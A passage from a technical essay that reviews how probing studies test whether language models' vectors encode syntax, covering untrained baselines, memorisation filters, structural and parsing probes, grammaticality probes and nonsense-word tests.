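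When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%, their untrained LSTM scored lower than a lookup table at part-of-speech tagging. They made the same comparison on a harder labelling task, CCG supertagging, where each label describes what a word must combine with. In "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "running" shows that the word needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to make a sentence. Their data has 1,327 supertags, compared with 45 part-of-speech tags. A sentence's supertags leave only a few possible parses.

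The table gives accuracies for the best layer of each network.

| Task | Probe training data | Lookup table | Untrained LSTM | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| | 1% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 94.8% |
| CCG supertags | All | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

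With all the data, the untrained network is about 3 points behind the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. On supertags, it beats the lookup table by almost 14 points and does slightly better than a trained language model that reads only from left to right, which scores 84.9%. The untrained network reads in both directions, and for this task seeing the words on the right seems to matter more than training. But with 1% of the data, the left-to-right model still scores 76.2%, while the untrained network no longer beats the lookup table. The best language model beats the table on supertags by 21 to 22 points at every data size.

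The untrained network was the best at naming neighbouring words in Zhang and Bowman's check for memorisation. If the language models tagged well only because their vectors preserved the neighbouring words, the untrained network should have tagged at least as well. It tagged worse, so the trained vectors must contain something else that helps. This could be just the class of the previous word rather than an analysis of the sentence. A network that kept that class but discarded the word's identity would be worse at naming neighbours and better at tagging.

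Training the probe on less data also favours models that encode useful information about words regardless of context. The bottom layer of each LSTM consists of word-type vectors, which contain no context. With all the data, probes on this layer label 90.6% of parts of speech correctly for the best language model and about 90.2% for the untrained network. With 1% of the data, the scores are 89.7% and 79.5%. The language model's full lead at that size is 15.3 points, so about two-thirds of it is already present in the bottom layer. On supertags, the bottom layer accounts for only about 8 points of the 22-point lead. For parts of speech, accuracy with a small training set therefore mostly reflects how well a model groups similar words, which lets the probe label words missing from its training data.

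### Dropping the test items that memorisation solves

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, kept the full training data but removed the test items that a probe could solve by exact memorisation. They used 17 datasets for ten tasks, including most of those that Tenney et al. and Liu et al. had used. They then compared top-layer vectors from BERT and RoBERTa with those from untrained versions of the same networks.

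These results are for BERT with a linear probe on the English Web Treebank, the English part of Universal Dependencies used in several of the earlier experiments. The scores on all items are derived from the percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.

| Task | BERT, all items | Untrained, all items | BERT, filtered | Untrained, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.4% | 63.5% | 79.7% | 25.9% |
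| Arc labels | 76.0% | 46.2% | 69.4% | 32.6% |
| Whether two words are linked | 69.7% | 66.4% | 66.5% | 62.7% |

Filtering widened BERT's lead over the untrained network from 31 to 54 points on parts of speech and from 30 to 37 on arc labels. The untrained network lost a larger share of its accuracy than the trained one in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as large a share in eight of those. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that untrained networks had seemed competitive largely because the test sets contained many items that a probe could solve by memorisation.

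The unfiltered scores don't fit this conclusion well. Before filtering, the untrained BERT was already 31 points behind the trained one on parts of speech, and its 63.5% was far below the 86% that a lookup table gets on this treebank. The puzzle came from LSTMs, whose untrained versions had scored within a few points of the trained ones. A linear probe apparently has trouble even identifying the word from the top layer of an untrained BERT. A probe with a hidden layer reaches about 74%, still below the lookup table. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether filtering would separate a trained LSTM from an untrained one.

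On deciding whether two words are linked, the small gap may have more to do with the probe than with BERT. For tasks on pairs, Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the two words' vectors. A linear probe on an average computes

*w* · (*a* + *b*)/2 = (*w* · *a*)/2 + (*w* · *b*)/2

where *a* and *b* are the vectors of the two words and *w* holds the probe's weights. Each word adds its own amount to the score, and no term compares one word with the other. Such a probe can learn that some words are often linked to others, but it can't check whether "love" and "blind" belong together. With a hidden layer, which can combine the two, BERT scored 79.3% on the filtered items and the untrained network 72.7%. A gap of under 7 points is still small for a task so close to parsing. The untrained network's score may come partly from distance, since linked words tend to be near each other and BERT's vectors contain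 information about position even before training.

Averaging also hides which word is the head, which is probably why BERT scored 76% on arc labels, far below the 91% that multilingual BERT reached with a larger probe in the eleven-language experiment.

Some datasets had little to filter out because memorisation solved few of their items. In a dataset of relations between two things, it solved only 3%. BERT still scored 55.1% there, against 22.4% for the untrained network, so removing easy items can't explain its lead. On a set of difficult pronouns, neither network did better than chance with the linear probe.

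### What the filter removed

Ray Choudhury and Kalra define exact memorisation as the case where a test item occurs in the training data with only one label. By their count, this covers 89.7% of the part-of-speech items in the English Web Treebank, 97.1% in *Wall Street Journal* text and 98.1% in OntoNotes, a collection of several kinds of text.

The definition can't produce these numbers. About 55% of the running words in *Wall Street Journal* text belong to types with more than one tag, so no more than about 45% should qualify. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also count the items that a probe could label correctly from the frequencies of each word's training labels. This frequency count should be at least as high as the exact count, because a frequency rule can also handle words with only one training label. But they report a frequency count of 42.0% for the newspaper text, and it is lower than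 the exact count in all 17 datasets.

The 42.0% is close to what the exact rule should give. The 97.1% is too high even for a table that picks each word's most frequent label, which gets about 92% on such text. That figure would fit a looser rule that removes a test word if it appears even once in training with the same label. "Love" as a noun would then count as memorisable even if 99 of its 100 training examples were verbs.

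If the code did that, the filtered tests contain only new words and known words in a class they never had in training. The tests are also small, with about 2,600 of 25,097 test words remaining in the web treebank and about 1,600 of 56,684 in the newspaper text.

### How much of the gap is built in

A test made of one system's failures will make that system look bad. Suppose two taggers each label 900 of 1,000 words correctly and make their mistakes independently. On the 100 words that tagger A got wrong, A scores 0% and B about 90%. On the 100 words that B got wrong, the result is reversed, although the taggers are equally good.

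The filter has a similar effect on the untrained network. The network's vectors identify words but contain no learned similarities between them, so a probe on them behaves much like a lookup table. Its accuracy was bound to collapse on a test that excludes everything a lookup could get right. BERT's accuracy was bound to fall less because BERT makes different mistakes. The 54-point gap therefore overstates how much better BERT is at labelling English words, though it does show that BERT's score depends much less on having seen the word with its correct label.

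A gentler filter removes only the words that the frequency count identifies as having a single training label. If the count is accurate, this leaves new words and ambiguous ones, and a lookup table can still get many of the ambiguous ones right. BERT scores about 92% on this test and the untrained network about 52%, so BERT's lead grows from 31 points to 40 instead of 54.

We also can't tell from the filtered scores whether BERT used context. Many of the remaining words are new to the probe, and spelling helps a lot in labelling those. The spelling-based method that Manning and Schütze describe labels more than 80% of unknown words correctly, and BERT scores 83.3% on the filtered newspaper text. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the filtered test also includes known words in unfamiliar roles, which are harder. But they are close enough that the experiment, which compared BERT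 only with untrained networks, also needed a probe on fastText or on BERT's own bottom layer.

### Are description-length probes unnecessary?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question description-length probes, which Voita and Titov had proposed partly because plain accuracy separated trained and untrained networks so poorly. They start from a standard approximation for the length of a code:

code length ≈ −log *P*(labels | best-fitting probe) + (*p*/2) log *n*

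Here *p* is the number of weights in the probe and *n* the number of examples. The second term penalises the probe's complexity and doesn't depend on what the vectors contain. For a linear probe with 16 labels, vectors of 768 numbers and the roughly 205,000 training words of the web treebank, it comes to about 109,000 bits, whether the vectors come from BERT or from random weights. Comparing code lengths would then only compare how well the probes fit, which an ordinary probe already measures.

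The argument holds for this formula, but Voita and Titov used other codes, which are shorter for a probe that learns quickly or can do without most of its hidden units. The approximation above doesn't give such a probe a shorter code, because it adds the same length for every weight, whatever the weight contributes. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit the claim to large datasets and don't offer it as a general criticism of information-theoretic probing.

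Even their formula measures fit by the probability the probe gives to the correct labels, so accuracy alone could miss a difference. Their results support a more modest claim, that a plain probe is enough to detect a difference as large as that between BERT and an untrained BERT.

### Seen and unseen words

A fairer test would compare words that the probe has seen with similar words that it hasn't. Simply dividing an ordinary test set into known and new words won't do, because the known words are mostly common and the new ones mostly rare. Rosa and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, solved this with a random split:

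1. Divide the training sentences at random into two halves.
2. Train the probe on one half only.
3. Call a word "seen" if it occurs only in that half, and "unseen" if it occurs only in the other half.
4. Compare the probe's accuracy on the seen and unseen words in a separate test set.

Chance alone decides which group a word ends up in, so the groups should be equally hard. Any advantage on seen words measures memorisation.

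They tried this on a Czech-to-English translation model, comparing its word-type vectors with its contextual vectors on part-of-speech labelling. Each cell gives accuracy on seen words, then unseen words.

| Vectors | Probe | 50 training sentences | 1,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-type | Linear | 98.5 / 74.3 | 97.0 / 82.8 | 93.5 / 88.0 |
| Word-type | Hidden layer | 98.5 / 76.6 | 97.7 / 89.8 | 98.4 / 94.2 |
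| Contextual | Linear | 90.5 / 87.3 | 94.7 / 93.9 | 95.8 / 95.9 |
| Contextual | Hidden layer | 97.7 / 93.3 | 96.8 / 94.9 | 97.7 / 96.1 |

Memorisation was strongest with the fewest training sentences, which complicates the advice to train probes on little data. A small training set makes memorising less useful, because it contains fewer of the test words, but the probe can still memorise. The results also support using linear probes to limit memorisation. On contextual vectors, the linear probe's advantage on seen words disappeared at 30,000 sentences, while a probe with a hidden layer still had a 1.6-point advantage.

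The linear probe scored 95.9% on words it had never seen, which is good evidence that the vectors contain general information about word classes. But most of that information doesn't require context. When the probe had a hidden layer and 30,000 sentences, the contextual vectors beat the word-type vectors on unseen words by only 1.9 points. The model treats each word as a single unit and has no access to its spelling, so training on translation must have made the vectors of nouns similar to one another, and those of verbs too.

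The method provides little evidence about common words. A word that occurs in *k* training sentences has about a (1/2)^*k* chance of appearing only in one given half. That is 50% for a word in one sentence, but about 0.1% for a word in ten. Rosa and colleagues accept the bias towards rare words, on the grounds that a network has to generalise most about words that are rare in its training data, but they count the scarcity of ordinary nouns and verbs as a shortcoming. The bias also means that the comparison rarely includes words like "love" and "can", for which context matters most.

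### Choosing the ambiguous words

The noun-verb challenge set of Elkahky and colleagues has the opposite emphasis, since many of its ambiguous words are common. They selected examples for the ambiguity of the word in its sentence rather than for one baseline's failures, so a lookup table could still score well. The cases that a word-type vector gets wrong there require context by definition.

The published accuracies are for complete taggers, some of which use the whole sentence, so they don't show what a frozen vector contains. Comparing the scores of a probe on contextual vectors and a probe on word-type vectors on such examples would answer the question about context more directly than the filtered treebanks do.

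An ambiguous word can still be easy for a reader to understand. One of Suvanto's examples is "She had to duck the bird flying towards her", with "duck" labelled as a noun. An English speaker would read it without hesitation, but a system that relies on the usual class of "duck" gets the word wrong.

### Training on easy words and testing on hard ones

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, sorted the words of the English Web Treebank into easy and hard ones, then trained a small probe on the easy ones and tested it on the hard ones. For parts of speech, a word is easy if it has its most frequent tag and hard otherwise. If "love" is usually a verb in the training data, the probe is trained only on its uses as a verb and tested on its uses as a noun.

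This is a severe test because the probe can learn every label in the easy training set from word identity, without using context. A probe that relies on word identity will mislabel every word in the hard set that it saw in training.

To account for the hard words' built-in difficulty, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained a second probe on easy and hard words together and tested it on the same hard words. Compared with a probe in an ordinary experiment, this control probe scored 11 to 35 points lower across BERT's layers, and the probe trained only on easy words scored 23 to 42 points lower. Much of the drop therefore comes from the choice of test words, and training only on easy words seems to lower the score by roughly another 10 points.

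Accuracy was very low in the first layers and much higher in the later ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the probe relies heavily on the word itself in the early layers and on more general information later. This improvement is better evidence of context than a high average score, since with the higher layers the probe moved away from the label that word identity suggested. The evidence isn't clean, because their hard cases also include words that never occurred in training, and with only 1,000 training sentences there must be many of those. The probe may have been able to label them from spelling alone.

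For arc labelling, Kunz and Kuhlmann split the data by the distance between the linked words. A probe trained only on links between adjacent words correctly labelled at most 46% of links longer than four words. Adding links of length two to the training data raised the best score to 62%, while a probe trained on all lengths reached 85% on these long links. Kunz and Kuhlmann say this gives no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge. But some relations, such as the one between two verbs joined by "and", rarely hold between neighbours, so the short links may have contained too few examples for the probe to learn those labels.

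Other ways of defining difficulty worked less well. Defining it by sentence length usually changed part-of-speech accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, because long sentences are full of easy words. Kunz and Kuhlmann also defined hard words as those on which similar probes had the largest penalties. Accuracy then fell sharply in layers 6 to 8, which are normally the best for this task. They call this criterion circular, since it fills the test with the probe's own mistakes. Removing everything that a lookup table can solve and then testing a lookup-like system has much the same flaw.

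They also warn against reading too much into a probe's failure. Many features may fit the easy examples equally well, and a probe that learns the wrong one will fail on the hard examples even if the vector also contains the right one. They still think false positives are the bigger danger in probing, because probes can learn so much from random vectors.

### When the advantage shrinks

In these experiments, making memorisation less useful usually widened the gap between trained and untrained networks. It can also reveal that a probe was less successful than it seemed. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to judge from a text how well its writer knows a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, with vectors from seven models of up to 8 billion parameters.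 Their baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

The probes and the baseline were scored on their agreement with the official proficiency levels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections, the probes averaged 0.587 and the baseline 0.446. When the test essays came from a collection left out of training, the averages fell to 0.379 and 0.336, reducing the probes' lead from 0.141 to 0.043.

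The shortcut was probably recognising which collection an essay came from. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 were at one of two lower-middle levels, while three-quarters of the essays in one English collection were at upper-intermediate level or above. A probe that can identify the language or the exam topic can therefore predict the level fairly well. Text lengths reveal much less about the source, which would explain why the baseline lost only 0.110 while the probes lost 0.208. With parts of speech, the untrained network had depended more on the shortcut, but here the probes on the trained models' vectors did, because those vectors contain much more information about the text, including its topic.

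The averages somewhat exaggerate the collapse, since they include some very poor combinations of probe and model. The best combination on familiar collections scored 0.740, and the best on unfamiliar ones scored 0.520, which is 0.184 above the baseline, although choosing the best combinations after seeing the results makes the probes look better than they are. Leaving out a collection also often removed a whole language from the training data. Arabic, Czech, Estonian, German and Italian each appeared in only one collection, so testing a probe on any of them introduced a new language as well as removing the probe's shortcuts, and the results don't separate the two effects.

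## Probes that need the whole sentence

Another way to make a probe's task harder is to have it predict the structure of a whole sentence instead of the label of one word or link. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues proposed dependency parsing as such a task. Their claim that easy tasks hide much of the syntax in contextual vectors depends mainly on the parsing results, because the lookup tables couldn't establish it.

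### A parser without its own context

Their probe is a simplified version of a parser that Timothy Dozat and Christopher Manning published in 2017. The original parser runs an LSTM over the sentence before comparing any words, so it can work out context for itself, even from word-type vectors. Pimentel and colleagues removed the LSTM. In their version, each word's vector passes separately through two small networks, one for its role as a possible head and one for its role as a dependent. The score for word *i* as the head of word *j* is

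*s*(*i*, *j*) = head(*i*) · *W* · dependent(*j*)

where *W* is a table of learned weights. Each weight multiplies one number from the head's vector by one from the dependent's, so the score can reflect how well the two words fit together. A parser of this kind is called biaffine because the score is linear in each of the two vectors. A softmax then turns the scores of a word's candidate heads into probabilities:

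*p*(*i* is the head of *j*) = exp *s*(*i*, *j*) / Σₖ exp *s*(*k*, *j*)

Suppose the parser gives these invented scores for "love is blind", where the root of the sentence attaches to an artificial "root" word:

| Dependent | Head: root | Head: love | Head: is | Head: blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 0 (4%) | – | 1 (11%) | 3 (84%) |
| is | 0 (9%) | 1 (24%) | – | 2 (67%) |
| blind | 1 (24%) | 0 (9%) | 2 (67%) | – |

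Choosing the most likely head for each word gets "love" and "is" right but attaches "blind" to "is". "Is" also attaches to "blind", so the result is a loop instead of a tree. The correct tree scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and none of the other eight trees scores above 5, so a parser that picks the highest-scoring tree gets all three heads right. The unlabelled attachment score, the percentage of words with the correct head, rises from 67% to 100%. The vectors are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from requiring a tree.

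### What parsing adds to the comparison

Pimentel and colleagues trained parsers of many sizes and measured each one's complexity by how well it could memorise heads that they had shuffled within each sentence. The hypervolumes were:

| Vectors | English | Finnish | Basque | Turkish | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| fastText | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
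| Random word-type vectors | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| One-hot | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

BERT has a clear lead over fastText in English, Finnish and Basque and a small one in Turkish. In Marathi it does worse than fastText and barely beats random vectors, probably because 3,000 words are too few to train a parser on. The table below gives BERT's lead as a percentage of fastText's hypervolume, with complexity measured by shuffled labels in all three tasks.

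| Language | Part of speech | Arc labels | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 16% | 43% |
| Finnish | 0% | 3% | 34% |
| Basque | 1% | 6% | 29% |
| Turkish | −3% | 5% | 11% |
| Marathi | −12% | 0% | −7% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. A part-of-speech probe chooses from a fixed list of labels, while a parser chooses from more candidate heads when a sentence is longer, so the same complexity score doesn't mean the same thing in both tasks. A low baseline also makes a percentage lead look larger. We can instead measure how much BERT closes the gap between fastText's hypervolume and 1. In English, it closes 16% of the gap for parts of speech, 35% for arc labels and 28% for parsing, so by this measure arc labelling shows BERT's advantage best. This measure isn't clearly better, because the largest attainable hypervolume is below 1 and may differ between tasks. But the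 result for Finnish doesn't depend on which measure we use, since BERT and fastText tie on parts of speech and are 0.13 apart on parsing.

Parsing does less to separate contextual models from one another. In English, BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT both score 0.57 and RoBERTa scores 0.54, a range of 0.03, compared with 0.02 on parts of speech. The odd result that the simplest probes do best with one-hot vectors also reappears on this harder task when the nuclear norm is used to measure complexity.

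### Does the parser do the work?

A parser can learn a lot of grammar from a treebank, so a good score may partly reflect that training rather than the vectors. But every set of vectors gets the same parser and treebank, so if the scores came only from the parser's training, fastText would do as well as the others.

This shows that BERT's vectors contain something useful that fastText's lack, but it need not be grammar. Word-type vectors like fastText's contain no information about word order. In "The dog saw the cat", both occurrences of "the" have the same vector, so the parser gives them the same scores and attaches both to the same noun, which must be wrong for at least one of them. A vector that recorded only the word and its position would solve this, because the parser could learn from the treebank that an article usually belongs to the next noun.

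Some of BERT's lead may therefore come from encoding each word's position in the sentence. An untrained encoder would be a better baseline than fastText for testing this. The parsing experiments in *Pareto Probing* don't include one, but an earlier study of syntax trees does.

### Reading a tree from distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the geometry of a sentence's word vectors reflects its syntax tree. They measured the distance between two words in the tree as the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away.

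The structural probe learns a single table of weights, *B*, and predicts the tree distance between words *i* and *j* as

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

which is the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. Training adjusts *B* to reduce the average absolute difference between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words in a sentence. To get a tree, Hewitt and Manning then take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

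In "love is blind", "love" and "is" are each one link from "blind" and two links from each other. If *B* places "blind" at (0, 0), "love" at (1, 0) and "is" at (0, 1), the squared distances are exactly 1, 1 and 2. Without squaring, the distance between "love" and "is" would be about 1.41 instead of 2. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances consistently worked better. A second probe of the same kind predicts how deep each word is in the tree, which identifies the root and the direction of the links.

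The table gives the share of links that the distance probe found in *Wall Street Journal* text, ignoring their direction.

| Vectors or rule | Links found |
|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo, bottom layer (word only) | 26.8% |
| Untrained LSTM on top of that layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT, 12 layers (layer 7) | 79.8% |
| BERT, 24 layers (layer 15) | 82.5% |

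ELMo's first contextual layer scores 50 points higher than its word-only layer, but putting an untrained network on top of the word-only layer already gains 33 of those points. Comparing ELMo only with word-type vectors would therefore greatly exaggerate how much syntax it learned. The gap between BERT and fastText in *Pareto Probing* could likewise exaggerate how much syntax BERT learned, though that experiment used a different kind of parser.

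The remaining 17.2 points are good evidence that ELMo learned something about sentence structure, and they support the case for harder tasks. Hewitt and Liang found a difference of only 0.9 points between ELMo's first layer and an untrained encoder on parts of speech in the same newspaper. Training removed about 24% of the untrained network's errors on parts of speech and about 43% of its errors on links. Because the untrained encoder also has access to word order, comparing ELMo with it makes a better case for parsing as a probing task than comparing ELMo with fastText does.

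The probe needs only a small part of each vector. It found no more links when *B* kept more than 64 or 128 of the 768 or 1,024 dimensions. Hewitt and Manning conclude that ELMo and BERT embed syntax trees in their vectors. The more cautious blog post notes that a probe can only show whether a model encodes a property in a form the probe can extract.

### The same probe with a parser's training goal

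Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked why a probe for syntax should learn distances at all, when researchers already had standard ways to train parsers. They kept the structural probe's distance function and number of weights but changed the penalty to

(length of the correct tree) − (length of the shortest tree)

where a tree's length is the sum of the predicted distances along its links. Suppose the predicted distances in "love is blind" are 1 for each of the two correct links and 4 between "love" and "is". The correct tree is then the shortest, so the parser pays no penalty. The structural probe would have an error of 2 on the pair "love" and "is", even though its tree would be perfect.

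Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser found more links in seven of them, including 11.1 points more in English. But the structural probe did better in all nine on a second measure from Hewitt and Manning's paper, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recalculated the distances from the predicted trees, the average difference fell to just 0.0006.

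These results are not very surprising, because each version did best at what it was trained to do. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend counting correct links, which researchers understand better, and argue that anyone who proposes a new measure should explain why it matters. Hewitt and Manning had already accepted that a more parser-like probe would find more links, but they wanted to test the stricter hypothesis that distances in the vector space match distances in the tree for every pair of words. A reviewer of the later paper objected that a probe trained to produce trees can't show whether the trees were there already. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances.

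The hypothesis about distances is worth testing for its own sake, but a structural probe's score is a poor estimate of how much syntax a model encodes. Changing the penalty altered the English result by 11.1 points without changing the vectors or making the probe larger. Comparing models is safer if every probe uses the same penalty. But Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested only multilingual BERT, so we don't know whether the parser's penalty would help an untrained network just as much.

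### Using a parsing probe to choose a model

Distances alone don't give the type or direction of a link, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses distances, training a structural probe with 64 dimensions on the English Web Treebank. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) introduced DepProbe to recover complete trees by adding a second linear map that scores each word for every possible relation to its head. DepProbe finds the links from distances, takes the word with the highest root score as the root, points all links away from it and gives each link its most likely label.

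If parsing probes measure something useful, their scores should help predict how well a model will work in a real parser. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Sort by Structure*, tested this on 46 model-language pairs across nine languages. For each pair, they trained DepProbe on the model's frozen vectors and separately trained a full biaffine parser while also updating the model (fine-tuning). Between any two pairs, the one with the higher probe score also made the better parser 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The calculation appears to pool all nine languages, so part of this success may come from predicting which languages are harder to parse.

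Most of the failures involved RemBERT, a multilingual model with 32 layers. Its probe scores were low, but after fine-tuning it produced the best parser in four of the nine languages. Without RemBERT, the probe was right 89% of the time. To check whether the linear probe had missed something, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained the full biaffine parser on frozen vectors. In English, this parser assigned the correct head and relation to 56% of words using RemBERT's vectors, compared with 74% using multilingual BERT's. RemBERT's low probe score was therefore a fair measure of its frozen vectors, but it poorly predicted how well the model would parse after fine-tuning.

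These results don't show that parsing ranks models better than a simpler task would, because the study wasn't designed to compare the two. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* even gives some support to arc labelling, since it found that information about relation types mattered more than information about tree shape, both for parsing performance and for transfer between languages.

### Probing for grammaticality

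Two studies from 2026 tested grammaticality, which, like a syntax tree, is a property of the whole sentence. "The cats licked themselves" is grammatical and "The cats licked itself" isn't, although either pronoun would be fine in another sentence. Both studies used newer models than BERT and tested whether a probe on the models' vectors separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the probabilities the models assign to them.

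Probability is an unreliable guide to grammaticality because it also depends on a sentence's length and subject matter. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give the example of "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which contains a common mistake. GPT-2 assigns it a probability 146 trillion times higher than that of a long but grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

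Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. Each probe received only the vector of the last token, usually the final punctuation mark. They then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had written or collected, including BLiMP's 67,000 sentence pairs, which cover 12 areas of grammar.

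They compared the probe with the model's average log-probability per token. On BLiMP, Gemma-2-9B's probe ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one 79% of the time, against 58% for probability. Within matched pairs, which differ by only a word or so, the figures were 88% and 75%. With OLMo-3-7B, the probe's lead was about 10 points on randomly paired sentences but only about 1 point on matched pairs. Much of the probe's advantage in that model therefore seems to come from ignoring differences in topic and length that matched pairs already remove.

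As a control, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on pairs where both sentences were grammatical but one was less plausible, such as an actor winning an award versus a battle. The probes did worse than probability at identifying the more plausible sentence, as expected if they mainly detect grammar. Adding probability as an input to the probe did not consistently improve its performance. The vectors do contain some information about probability, since another linear probe could partly recover it from them.

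### Transfer between constructions and languages

The random errors in Wang and colleagues' training data look little like the mistakes in BLiMP, so success there suggests that the probe learned something fairly general. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this more systematically by training probes on one construction and testing them on others. They used 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, and a probe that is even simpler than an ordinary linear classifier. It takes the average vector of the grammatical training sentences and subtracts the average of the ungrammatical ones:

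*θ* = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

After centring the vectors, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if *θ* · *h* is positive. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful if it did significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points.

A probe was trained on each of 40 BLiMP constructions and tested on all 40. At the end of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out tests on the same area of grammar as the training construction lowered the rate by only about 2 points on average. The probes found no signal in the token just before a sentence became ungrammatical, so they weren't just detecting differences in the sentences' opening words.

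However, the standard for success is low, so a probe can transfer to almost every construction and still be wrong about a third of the time. In the five models with the strongest results, the average accuracy on English was 66.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and Kim's controls for other influences are more convincing. In one, they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had really learned to detect probability should then fail on ordinary test sentences, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. In another, they estimated a direction φ for properties such as plausibility and truth, and removed it from the probe:

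*θ*′ = *θ* − (*θ* · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

This made little difference, whereas removing the average direction of other grammaticality probes in the same way reduced accuracy to about chance. The separation isn't complete, because grammaticality probes also succeeded on 11% of tests for plausibility, truth and similar properties, compared with 56% of tests for grammar.

Transfer between languages depended on the model. In the Llama models, Li and Kim's English probes worked almost as well on other languages as probes trained on those languages, but they worked much less well in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues' English probes mostly beat probability in six other languages. In Swedish, Gemma-2-9B's probe had an 83% chance of ranking a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one, compared with 66% for probability. On matched pairs in Dutch, though, probability did better in all four models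 tested.

### Probes against probabilities

The two studies got different results when they compared probes with the model's probabilities on matched English pairs. Wang and colleagues' probe did at least slightly better than the probabilities in all six of their models. Li and Kim's probe trailed the probabilities by as much as 13.4 points in small models and led by up to 6.9 points in larger ones. Differences between the probes may explain much of this, since Wang and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of sentences and chose the best layer, while Li and Kim used 1,600 sentences and always took the last layer. So how much grammar the vectors seem to contain beyond what the probabilities show depends on how much help the probe gets, as it did with parts of speech.

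Both comparisons also train the probe on labelled examples but use the model's probabilities without such training. Neither study's main experiments include an untrained network or a probe on word-type vectors as a baseline, which would show how much of the task can be done without learned grammar. Shuffled labels can't replace these baselines, because a probe that relies on a real but shallow cue would also outperform one trained on shuffled labels.

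Some BLiMP pairs seem to allow shallow solutions. Choosing between "these dogs" and "these dog" requires only neighbouring words, and Gemma-2-9B's probe got 99% of pairs of this type right. It got only 78% right on island effects, which are limits on what a question can ask about. For example, recognising the problem in "What did Ann leave because Bob broke?" requires relating "what" to a verb inside another clause. Comparing the two sentences' probabilities gave the right answer for 65% of the island pairs, so the probe does better on a harder construction. But its BLiMP average combines such pairs with ones that two adjacent words can settle.

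## Changing the sentences or the vectors to see what the probe relies on

Something other than grammar may still explain a good score on a whole-sentence task. Content words often indicate their own roles. If a sentence contains "chef", "chopped" and "onion", for example, the chef probably did the chopping. Word position can also help. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing the test sentences, or the text the model learned from, so that a shortcut disappears or leads to the wrong answer.

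### Invented words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test set of the English Web Treebank with invented words that had the same grammatical form, and left the function words alone. "The dog chases the cats" might become "The plone druses the scays". They took the idea from Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", where readers can tell that "the slithy toves" is plural without knowing what a tove is. The replacement removes the meaning of the content words but leaves the correct syntax tree unchanged, so a probe that relies only on grammar should do as well as before.

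They trained the structural probe and the variant with a parser's training goal on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On the nonsense sentences, the share of links that the parser variant found was 15.4 percentage points lower on average. BERT still beat a baseline made of fastText vectors and BERT's position vectors by 20.4 points. The probe had therefore been relying partly on meaning, but meaning can't account for BERT's whole lead.

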